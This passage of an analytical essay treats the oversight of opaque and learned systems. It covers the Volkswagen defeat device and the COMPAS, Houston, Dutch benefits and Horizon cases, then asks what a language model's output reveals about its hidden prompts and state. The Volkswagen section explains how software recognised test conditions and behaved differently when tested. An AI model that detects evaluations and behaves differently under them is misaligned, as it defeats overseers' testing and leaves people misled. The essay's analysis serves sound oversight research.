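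The rank test for functional observability does not help her because it requires a known row, and she is still looking for the row. The formula corresponds to the row [4 −2], but every quantity of this form passes the test, since appending any row to an identity matrix leaves its rank unchanged.

She can find the formula if she has another way to measure the water. She pours in 10 litres and reads activations of 3 and 1, then lowers the level to 5 litres and reads 2 and 1.5. If the formula is pa + qb, where a and b are the two activations, then 3p + q = 10 and 2p + 1.5q = 5, so p is 4 and q is −2. A third volume would test whether the formula holds more widely. Researchers use the same idea on a larger scale when they train probes, which are small classifiers that read one property from a network's activations. Physicists were once in a similar position with temperature. Before anyone worked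 out that temperature reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, Weinberg's tape would have contained the temperature of the water, but nobody could have read it off.

The engineer succeeded because she could say what she was looking for and measure it independently. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a language model is misleading its user. To fit a formula, she needs cases where she already knows whether the model is misleading, and people will disagree about some of them, such as a reply that is accurate but leaves out an important fact. She can create clear cases by instructing the model to lie, but a formula that works on those may not work when the model misleads a user without being told to.

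Other questions have a definite answer that nobody can calculate in time. Whether the controller will ever heat an empty tank depends on its weights and on every possible input. With ten sensor readings that can each take 100 values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. A mathematical proof might cover them all at once. The proof is one line long for an ordinary thermostat with a cut-off switch, but there may be no known proof for a large network.

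Observability is therefore different from *interpretability*, the extent to which people can identify which function of a system's state answers their questions, and compute it. The open network is observable but hard to interpret. The cart with only a speedometer is the opposite case, because everyone understands what "position" means, but nobody can determine the cart's position from the readings.

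Premise 3 is false if it means that learned systems have no model, and too sweeping if it means that people can understand nothing about them. A narrower claim is defensible, that nobody can yet say how to compute some of the facts an overseer needs from the system's state. Whether this matters for a particular system depends on which facts those are. A controller that nobody can interpret as a whole may be safe to use if the engineer can read its estimate of the water level and needs to know nothing else.

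### Kroll's objection

The computer scientist Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, denies that any software is wholly inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, and whoever puts it into use has decided that it is fit for that purpose. Others can examine that decision by asking what the requirements were, who set them, which alternatives the designers rejected and how anyone knows that the system meets the requirements. They can also measure the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll considers it a "category error" to call the system a black box, because doing so blames the machine for what its owners chose to build and conceal.

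Kroll also doubts that explanations of individual decisions help much. A program can attach a plausible explanation to a wrong answer, and people tend to trust answers that come from machines. In Kroll's example, a lending model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans. An explanation that mentioned the clothes would describe the model correctly, but good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, so a review of the design should reject the model.

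Much of the objection is right. A lender that cannot explain why its model is fit for use is at fault, however complicated the model is, and Kroll calls this failure malpractice. The review of the clothing rule also shows that an overseer can find a serious defect without following any of the calculations.

It weakens the argument about oversight less, because people can know what a machine is for without knowing what state it is in. Everyone who looks after the water tank knows that the thermostat should hold the water near 60 °C, but they may not know that it has stuck. With a learned system, the designers choose the data, the measure of error and the training method, but the training program sets the weights. The design documents may therefore explain all of the designers' choices and still not contain the rule that the system follows, such as the rule about clothes.

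Kroll concedes much of this. He writes that the mechanisms of learned systems are generally difficult to understand, that reviewers generally cannot get information about the design, and that audits can never be guaranteed to uncover how a system works. He answers that all of this results from choices, since a responsible developer could have built something easier to examine. That may be so, but his objection mainly concerns who is responsible for weak oversight. It doesn't help an overseer who has to deal with the system as it is.

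Kroll offers aviation as evidence that complex systems can still come with strong safety guarantees. The paper appeared two weeks before the Lion Air crash. The information about MCAS existed and withholding it was a choice, so the crash does not refute Kroll. But it shows that an explanation does little to help people who do not have it when they need it.

### Testing outcomes, and the Volkswagen software

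A simpler objection is that overseers can ignore the inside of a machine and test what it does. This is often good advice. If an inspector tries a system in 3,000 situations picked at random from ordinary use and finds no failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. She can do this without knowing how the system works, provided the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use and the system behaves in a test as it does at other times.

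Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently in emissions tests than on the road. Regulators measure a car's exhaust on a *dynamometer*, a set of rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The car follows a fixed speed profile, which regulators publish so that anyone can repeat the test fairly. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the main American profile, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. In the same time, a car on a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 63 kilometres. A program with access to a clock and the distance travelled can therefore distinguish many ordinary journeys from a test.

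Volkswagen's software ran the full emission controls only when time, distance and other measurements matched those of a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to health, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The controls had drawbacks that a driver would notice. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's Attorney General alleging that in normal use the soot filter would last only 50,000 miles, when the rules required 120,000.

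The tests that exposed the cars began because the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet the strict American limits, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the emissions research centre at West Virginia University. The ICCT hired the centre to drive three diesel cars around California in 2013 with portable measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, as Transport & Environment's *VW caught cheating emissions tests by US regulators after ICCT tip-off* reports, and Fortune (2015) identifies the third as a BMW.

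Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported the results without naming the makes:

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on five road routes |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW | not tested | within the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly route |

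On a separate drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the Passat averaged 0.26 grams per kilometre, six times the limit, so the limit was about 0.043. The Jetta's laboratory emissions were therefore about half the limit, and its road emissions were roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory emissions.

Thompson and colleagues checked the cars' computers for fault codes and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, whereas the laboratory test includes a cold start, which usually produces more nitrogen oxides. This difference should have lowered the road results relative to the laboratory ones.

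In Hermann and Krener's terms for nonlinear systems, the published speed profile is one input, and inspectors could not tell a compliant car from a Volkswagen by their results under it. A drive up a mountain is another input, and under it the results differed. Moore had shown that no experiment can rule out every other machine, and in this case someone had deliberately built a machine that the test could not rule out. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch, which supplied the engine computers, created the code and that Volkswagen switched it on.

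The road measurements showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. Thompson and colleagues considered technical explanations for some of the Jetta's emissions, such as the periodic cleaning of its soot filter, and warned against general conclusions from three cars. Transport & Environment recounts that Volkswagen disputed the findings and carried out a recall that did not solve the problem. Volkswagen engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator on 3 September 2015, more than 15 months after the report. The software had been in cars since the 2009 model year, and the EPA's case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles.

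Access to the software let Contag and colleagues see how the mechanism worked. They used copies of Bosch's technical documents, which car enthusiasts had been trading online, to interpret the code. They then wrote a program that searched 926 versions of engine software for the same code and found potential *defeat devices*, the legal term for such software, in 406 of them. They also found a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

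The case shows that passing a fixed, published test is not enough. Road measurements are also tests of outcomes, so the case does not refute testing in general. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices, and ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a seven-step method for detecting suspicious changes in emission controls by testing only the vehicle. Testing can work if the tester varies the conditions in ways that the software cannot recognise. Even then, it may reveal a fault without its cause, and only after some harm has occurred. That delay may be acceptable for a car that pollutes too much, since it can be repaired later, but not for an aircraft that is descending.

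The Volkswagen case also supports only part of the argument about opacity. People wrote the software, and people with the documents could read it, so the case is evidence about closed systems but not learned ones. Kroll could cite it as an example of opacity that a company chose to create.

### Human officials

Learned systems often take over work from people, who are opaque too. Kroll notes that societies let humans make decisions even though nobody understands how they do it. A loan officer can give a reason for refusing an application, but she may be mistaken about what influenced her, and no inspector can find the answer by examining her brain activity.

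Organisations add further opacity. The essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* argues that rulers set up bureaucracies because they could not be everywhere at once, and that the bureaucracies themselves then became hard to see into. States responded with trained specialists, quality controls, records and courts. On this view, large language models intensify an old problem for government rather than creating a new kind of problem.

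One reply is that overseers understand people better than learned systems. A manager knows from experience that a tired clerk makes more mistakes and that a clerk with a grudge may treat someone unfairly. She can question the clerk and compare the answers with what colleagues remember. Institutions have had centuries to adapt to these failings, but little time to adapt to those of learned systems. Clerks also differ from one another, so one clerk's odd rule affects only that clerk's cases, whereas a single program can apply the same odd rule to every case in the country.

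The essay adds that learned systems make it harder to learn from disasters. After a plane crash, investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to reconstruct what happened. According to the essay, language models have no equivalent. This is only partly right. Kroll points out that developers can make any program reproducible, including one that uses randomness. If an operator stored a model's inputs, weights and random choices, investigators could replay the failure exactly. But as with the fully readable network, the replay would show every activation without showing which ones explain the mistake.

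Software is easier to test than an official in one respect, because an auditor can reset it. She can submit a loan application, reset the program and submit the same application with only the applicant's name changed. If the program's random choices are also the same, any difference in the result must come from the name. She can't reset a loan officer, who will remember the first application. Resetting the program serves the same purpose as the second copy in Moore's example. But if the program is closed, its owner decides whether anyone outside can run the experiment.

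The comparison with people therefore limits the conclusion but does not overturn it. Suppose a bank scored applicants using a published table of points for income, savings and past repayments. An applicant could add up her own points and spot a mistake. If a closed, learned model replaces the table, she loses that ability and gets nothing in return. But if the model replaces an officer who decided by instinct and kept no notes, and a regulator can test a copy of the model, oversight may improve.

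### The argument restated

All four premises survive in a weaker form, and so does the conclusion:

1. An overseer must know certain facts about a system's state when the right action depends on them and the harm would be hard to reverse by the time results appear.
2. She must infer these facts from outputs, using a model that covers at least the facts she needs.
3. For some of these facts, nobody can yet say which function of a learned system's state gives them, even when every number is open to inspection.
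4. The owner of a closed system can withhold the model and many of the outputs. Outsiders can sometimes make their own measurements or obtain the documents, but this takes time, and the owner may mislead them meanwhile.
5. So oversight weakens when a learned or closed system replaces one from which overseers could get the facts they needed, unless somebody provides another way to get them.

In this form, the conclusion depends on what each system replaces and who has access to it, so it has to be checked case by case. Premises 3 and 4 also call for different remedies. A law forcing a company to publish its weights would address secrecy, but recipients would still have to work out what the weights meant. A new method for interpreting activations would help the company's engineers but not a regulator who can see only the answers.

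## Automated decisions that people could not check

A person affected by an automated decision often sees only the output, such as a risk score or a demand for money. To contest it, she has to work out which facts and rules produced it. In the four cases below, people could not do that, and some of them lost their jobs, their savings or their freedom. These losses alone do not show that opacity caused the harm, because a harsh rule does damage even when everyone can read it. To judge the effect of opacity, we need to compare each system with one that has the same rules but lets people see the part that was hidden.

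### A risk score at a sentencing hearing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecution believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a report on him, which came with scores from COMPAS, a program the company Northpointe designed to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their treatment.

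COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to compare the defendant with other people. It gives scores from one to ten for pretrial risk, the risk of reoffending in general and the risk of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report warned that such scores should not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited them when he refused probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

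Loomis appealed. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he could check a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including how many times police had arrested him (12), and point out wrong answers. But Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret, so neither he nor the judge could find out how much each answer counted.

Loomis and the state disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis contended that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state contended that the program assessed everyone in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same gender. The score from before that comparison would settle the matter, because changing "male" to "female" on an otherwise identical form would change that score only if Loomis was right. But Loomis had only the bars showing the final scores, which the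 same change could affect on either account.

The secrecy also made the score hard to weigh against the other evidence. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already considered. He later said that the scores had reinforced his view of Loomis. If most of a score comes from the criminal record, a judge who considers both counts the same facts twice. Without the weights, nobody could tell how much new information the score added.

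In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS risk scores, as long as the scores do not determine the sentence and the judge gives independent reasons for it. The court also required written warnings on every report, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, and that some studies suggest they rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. Judges can learn from these warnings that a score may be wrong, but they cannot use them to check the score in a particular case.

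Northpointe had asked to submit a brief on the history and accuracy of COMPAS, but the court refused without comment. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, called the refusal a mistake, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get." The judges had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers.

The case is weak evidence that opacity caused harm. The trial judge said that he would have given the same sentence without the scores, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had not mentioned them. The judge may have been wrong about what influenced him, but his other reasons were on the record. Part of the problem was also that a tool meant for planning treatment was used at sentencing, and publishing its formula would not have made it suitable for that.

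The secrecy may not have made COMPAS much more accurate either. Abrahamson cites a study in which a model that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. That model is simple enough for a court to print on the report itself.

### Teacher ratings in Houston

A secret score counted for more in Houston's public schools, where from 2012 to 2014 half of a teacher's appraisal depended on her students' progress. Where it could, the district measured that progress with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the average growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the difference is. If her students improved by 3 points less than average and the standard error is 2, the result is −1.5. A result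 below −1 counts as "below" expected growth, and one below −2 as "well below".

In 2012 the district made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and judged school principals partly on whether the district met that goal.

The record in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2017) shows that nobody outside SAS could check a teacher's score. SAS withheld its program from both the district and the teachers. The district did not verify the scores or hire anyone else to do so, and it conceded that teachers who tried to calculate their own would fail. The teachers' expert witness also failed to calculate the scores, although he saw far more of the code than any teacher could.

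Suppose a teacher has 25 students, the standard error is 1 and her correct result is −1.99. Somebody mistypes one student's growth as half a point too low. The class average falls by 0.02, her result becomes −2.01, and her rating drops from "below" to "well below". She sees only the −2.01. Even if she found the error, the district would not promptly correct it, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could change other teachers' scores.

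The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory's samples were gone. An appeals court had held that the controllers should have been able to test the samples themselves. In May 2017 Smith let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward. He suggested that if a secret formula is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy rather than force disclosure of the formula.

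The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed there was pretty good evidence that EVAAS scores correlate with teachers' effect on test results.

The case never reached a final judgment. In October 2017 the district agreed to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees and to stop using the method, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method that union said* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, which was on the winning side, said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

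The record proves that teachers could not check their scores. It does not identify a teacher who lost her job because of a wrong score, although the secrecy would have hidden such a mistake. Much of the damage may have come from the district's management rather than the secrecy. The district chose the retention target and the sharp cut-off at −2, and both would have been risky even with a published formula.

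Publishing the program would not have let a teacher check her own score, because the score depends on the results of all the students in the comparison, and she could not see most of those records. An independent auditor with both the program and the records could have checked it for her.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare for about 583,000 households. It pays in advance, checks afterwards and reclaims any overpayment. From 2011, the tax administration's benefits office focused increasingly on fraud, partly for political reasons. It wrongly treated parents as fraudsters, and some had to pay back thousands of euros.

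From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a learned model to choose some of the people it examined over childcare and rent benefits. The finance ministry described the model in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Employees chose the indicators, such as income, number of children and the distance between home and childcare. The program then compared thousands of applications that staff had already found correct or incorrect to calculate how much each indicator should count. For example, if errors were more common when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, it could use 10 kilometres as a threshold.

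Every month, before the payments went out, the model gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2. Employees then examined the applications with the highest scores by hand.

Those employees saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. The parents saw a delayed payment and, often, a request for documents, so they could not tell that a model had selected them, let alone why. The office wrongly cut the benefit if the documents did not arrive or if it failed to register them properly.

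The amounts grew large because the office applied the law strictly. According to a second letter, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), until the end of 2019 an employee could stop and reclaim a childcare benefit because information was missing or because parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Suppose a family received €10,000 and still owed the childcare provider €200. A proportionate rule might have cost them a few hundred euros, but the strict rule put the full €10,000 at risk.

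Between 2014 and 2019, employees examined about 79,000 people whom the model had selected. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry says this is partly because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, revealed the use of nationality. After a tip in 2017, it asked the tax administration about nationality. The tax administration replied that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks, but in April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that its answers had been wrong or incomplete. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* recounts that investigators went to the office that month and obtained eight *scorecards*, which listed the points the model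 gave for each indicator. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the nationality indicator was worth 8 points and the other −1.

The regulator could therefore see how this learned model used nationality, but only as far back as the scorecards went. Nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could not confirm the tax administration's statement that it had used the indicator since 2013. An employee had also deleted the results of separate database searches that counted applicants by nationality.

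The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines totalling €2.75 million on the finance minister in November 2021 for unlawful handling of nationality data. It emerged in 2022 that another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was linked to nationality because it showed how long the person had been in the country. It also emerged that the office had passed risk scores to teams that investigated fraud, which the Ministerie van Financiën had earlier denied to parliament.

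The rival explanation, that the harm came from the law, is strong here. The model influenced which families had to pay for small errors, but the strict rules determined how much they paid. If the office had picked families at random, the same rules would still have ruined some of them. Under milder rules, being selected by the model would mostly have meant delays and paperwork, though the selection would still have been discriminatory.

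The model's opacity probably helped the selection continue, since an employee who saw nationality among the reasons for a selection might have objected. But the office could have found the pattern without understanding the model, by counting the people it selected. The Ministerie van Financiën concedes that the office evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield but did not think enough about the results as a whole.

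### The Post Office's Horizon system

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office, a state-owned company, began introducing in its British branches in 1999. The computer company Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, had to compare the cash they counted with the amount Horizon calculated from recorded transactions. If the cash fell short, the Post Office usually treated the difference as the sub-postmaster's debt, and sometimes as a crime. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

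A shortfall can mean that cash is missing or that the recorded amount is too high. The sub-postmaster sees only the difference between the recorded amount and the cash, just as the cart's faulty sensor showed only the sum of position and offset. In one fault, a screen for confirming a cash delivery failed to close, and each further press of a key recorded the delivery again. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded an £8,000 delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, and showed £24,000 as missing.

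A second record, such as the amount sent, could expose an error like this one. But Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs and its log of known errors, and sub-postmasters had no direct access to either. English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and the defendants needed Fujitsu's records to produce that evidence.

The Post Office maintained for years that nobody outside a branch could alter that branch's transactions. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, contradicted this on the BBC in 2015 and later in court, and the Post Office corrected its position during a lawsuit by 555 claimants. The claimants obtained thousands of entries from the error log, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. In the Horizon judgment in *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that faults had repeatedly caused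 false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions without a sub-postmaster's knowledge.

By then the Post Office had known of a serious problem for years. In 2013 one of its lawyers, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had not told the courts about faults he knew of. The people convicted did not see this advice until 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* because of failures to investigate and disclose. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

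Of the four cases, the Post Office case is the best evidence that a closed system did harm. With the error log and the transaction records, many defendants could have raised doubts about the figures, and a court could hardly have convicted them on those figures alone. The Post Office also had reasons not to look for faults, because it was creditor, investigator and often prosecutor in the same case. Those reasons are another possible explanation for the harm, but they mostly explain why the Post Office withheld the records, which is consistent with the withholding having done harm.

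### Why nobody could check

Very different systems produced these failures:

| Case | System | Who could have looked inside | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Statistical score with a secret formula | Northpointe | Use for a purpose it was not designed for |
| Houston | Statistical rating with secret code | SAS | A target for removing low-rated teachers |
| Dutch benefits | Learned model with readable scorecards | The benefits office | Strict rules on repayment |
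| Horizon | Ordinary accounting software | Fujitsu, and the Post Office in part | A prosecutor with an interest in the result |

None of these cases tests the claim that overseers need some facts that nobody can yet compute from a learned system's state. The Dutch model was learned, but its rules fitted in a table. COMPAS and EVAAS also drew on statistics from past cases, but secrecy kept outsiders from finding out whether the formulas were too complicated to understand. Horizon's programmers wrote its rules by hand.

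The cases support the claim about closed systems, but they also show institutions that, unlike Kalman's observer, ignored information they had or could have requested. Such institutions would have ignored a more readable model too. Houston could have insisted on an audit before it signed a contract with SAS. The Dutch office could have compared the people it selected with everyone who received the benefit, as the ministry did in 2022.

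### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that the common demand for an explanation of the model is too narrow a response to opaque decisions, because problems often start outside the model, in its purpose, in the assumptions behind it or in how staff use it. They also object to making individuals responsible for understanding systems they usually have no choice about.

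Under a proposed alternative called *reviewability*, the organisation keeps suitable records at each stage so that others can reconstruct and assess the whole process. The stages include commissioning the system, choosing the training data, testing, individual decisions, their effects and any later investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law, which treats decision-making as a process that starts before the decision itself and extends to its consequences.

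In Kalman's terms, the records are extra outputs that preserve information before it is erased. For a Dutch benefit application, the equivalent records would include the scorecard in use that month, the applicant's value on every indicator, the documents that arrived and the employee's reasons. The total score would not be enough, because different combinations of indicator values can add up to the same total.

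Cobbe and colleagues add *unwitting opacity* to the kinds Burrell described. It arises when people fail to record something because they do not realise anyone will need it. The undocumented training of the Dutch model may be an example. Recording everything would not solve the problem, because too much information, or information in the wrong form, can also hide what matters, as the alarms did at Three Mile Island. A court, a regulator and a benefit claimant need different records.

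Horizon shows the limits of record-keeping, because Fujitsu had logs of the faults but the sub-postmasters had no access to them. Reviewability therefore requires someone with the right to demand the records and a reason to read them. Privacy is another difficulty, because the records contain personal data. The Dutch employee who deleted the nationality searches said he did so because of data protection rules.

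A review after the event may also come too late to help the people affected. Some records can reveal a problem sooner. If the benefits office had counted its selections by nationality every month, it could have seen the pattern in 2013 or 2014.

### The right to an explanation

The two American courts relied on the constitutional right to due process. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check his answers and argue against a score that did not determine his sentence. In Houston, a teacher could lose her job because of her score, and the court thought she needed a way to test the calculation. Neither court ordered a company to reveal its formula.

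The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

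The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. A complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a lender tells an applicant that she would have passed with an income €200 a month higher, she can check whether it used the right income, but not the rest of the calculation.

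A company that claims a trade secret must submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. In Houston, such a procedure could have let a judge examine the EVAAS code without making it public.

The GDPR right mainly concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Dutch parents would have had a harder argument, because the model selected whom to examine and an employee then decided whether to pay.

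Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used for credit, employment and public benefits. The Act's other requirements for these systems include automatic logging, and most were due to apply from 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. Even then, an organisation that uses a high-risk system may have to keep the logs for only six months, unless another law or the system's purpose requires longer. When the Dutch regulator inspected the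 benefits office in April 2019, six months of logs would not have shown how the model had scored a family in 2015.

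## What a language model's text reveals about its state

A log of a language model's work is mostly text, including the prompt, the answer and often the *chain of thought*, which is the intermediate reasoning the model writes before it answers. A person reading the log is like Kalman's observer, with tokens as the readings. She may be able to infer all of the model's state or very little of it, depending on what she counts as the state and how much of the text she can see.

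### The window of tokens

A language model calculates each new token from the most recent tokens, up to a fixed number called the *context length*. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, treated this window of tokens as the state and asked whether the model's output reveals it. Their equations resemble Kalman's:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + b u(t)

y(t) = φ(x(t))

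u(t) = π(y(t))

Here x is the window. The matrix A moves every token back one place and drops the oldest, and b puts the new token, u, into the free place. The network φ turns the window into a score for each possible next token, and π picks a token from the scores.

Suppose the window holds only four tokens, each a whole word, and a reader has not seen the prompt:

| Words written so far | What the reader knows of the window |
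|---|---|
| 0 | ? ? ? ? |
| 1 | ? ? ? the |
| 2 | ? ? the tank |
| 3 | ? the tank is |
| 4 | the tank is full |

After reading t tokens of a language model's output, a reader knows the last t places in its context window. Once t reaches the context length, she knows the model's entire state (Theorem 1 in the paper). If the window holds four words, for example, she knows all of it after four words, though she still doesn't know what the prompt was. If the log includes the prompt, she knows the window from the start.

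The proof depends only on how the window moves, so it holds for any network. The theorem assumes that the program picks tokens by a fixed rule, but picking them at random would not hide the window either, because the reader sees each chosen token.

In most conversations, the answer is much shorter than the context window, so the theorem helps only a reader who also has the prompt. A 500-token answer, for example, fills only 0.5% of a 100,000-token window.

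### Hidden prompts and hidden memory

Companies that offer language models often put a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the user cannot see, before the user's text. In Liu and colleagues' equations for this case, the system prompt stays at the front of the window, so part of the window remains hidden from the user however long the answer gets. The user can rule out a particular system prompt only if it would have led to different text.

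Liu and colleagues tested how often this happens on two models that are now old and small, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA-2-7B. They put a hidden one-token prompt before ordinary sentences that served as user prompts, then let the model write up to 100 tokens, always choosing the highest-scoring token. They repeated this with 100 different hidden tokens and looked for the largest group that produced identical text. That group contained about 35 per cent of the hidden tokens for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. Each hidden token produced its own sequence of activations, so a user could not tell apart the same percentages of internal trajectories.

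A hidden prompt does not have to consist of words. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, and it can also process a list that matches no token, such as one halfway between the lists for "cat" and "dog". When Liu and colleagues used averages of ten random tokens as hidden prompts, the largest group was about 70 per cent for GPT-2 and 15 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B.

These percentages describe the largest group, so they overstate how little a typical answer reveals. A single hidden token also has little influence on what a model writes, whereas real system prompts can be pages long and affect the text more. And if two hidden prompts always lead to the same answers, the user may not care which one the company chose.

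A language model can produce identical text under two different conditions and then diverge. Liu and colleagues constructed a hidden prompt that left the beginning of an answer unchanged. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B gave the same definition of a language model with and without the hidden prompt. It then described what such models do when the prompt was absent, but sent the reader to a web link when it was present.

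A better prompt can reveal more about a model's hidden state. For GPT-2, Liu and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate a user prompt that would separate 1,000 hidden tokens as well as possible. It reduced the largest group of tokens that still couldn't be told apart to about ten, or 1 per cent. An ordinary user of a closed model could not calculate such a prompt without the weights, and could not type it because it is a list of numbers rather than words.

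Hidden memory causes a similar problem. Some models that feed numbers instead of words back into the window are neither observable nor reconstructible (Theorem 2 in the paper). For example, a model could carry from one token to the next a number that never affects what it writes, like the difference between Kalman's two identical units.

Liu and colleagues also gave the two models a simple memory of this kind, a blend of the highest-scoring candidates for the previous token. The user knew how the memory started but not how many candidates, from 1 to 20, went into the blend. About 80 per cent of the settings gave the same text for GPT-2, and about 30 per cent did for LLaMA-2-7B.

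A model can keep memory outside its text and still be observable. Mamba, a type of language model, carries a list of numbers from token to token and updates it with a version of Kalman's equation in which the matrices change with the input. The last few tokens do not determine this list, but anyone with the weights, the starting values and every token since the start can recompute it exactly.

### What counts as the state

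The state of an ordinary language model with fixed weights, by Kalman's definition, is the contents of its context window. These contents determine the probability of every continuation, and tokens that have dropped out of the window cannot improve the prediction. The activations are not part of the state in this sense, because the network calculates them from the window's contents.

Liu and colleagues call the activations the model's "mental state", but stress that they are not suggesting language models are sentient. An engineer with the weights can recompute every activation in this second kind of state from the text in the context window, but a user of a closed model can't, even if she has seen every word.

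| What someone wants to know | Does the visible text determine it? |
|---|---|
| The window, with nothing hidden | Yes |
| The window, with a hidden system prompt | Only the visible part |
| Memory carried outside the text | Only with the weights, the starting values and the full record |
| The activations | Only with the weights and the whole window |
| What the activations represent | Not in general, even with every number |

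The claim that language models are observable is correct for the context window, whose words an overseer can read. But she usually wants to know why the model wrote those words or what it will do next, and being able to observe the window does little to answer either question.

### Steering without seeing

Research on the controllability of language models came before research on their observability. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2023) treats the prompt as a control input and studies which outputs a prompt can produce. A user who tries different wordings until she gets a good answer is controlling the model informally. She doesn't need to know anything about its activations, just as the operator of the cart with a motor and a speedometer can drive it without knowing where it is.

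In tests by Liu and colleagues, each hidden prompt produced its own internal trajectory. They point out that the company running the model, by choosing the prompt, also chooses among trajectories that look the same to the user. They add that this does not make the model controllable in Kalman's sense, which would require prompts that can reach any internal state.

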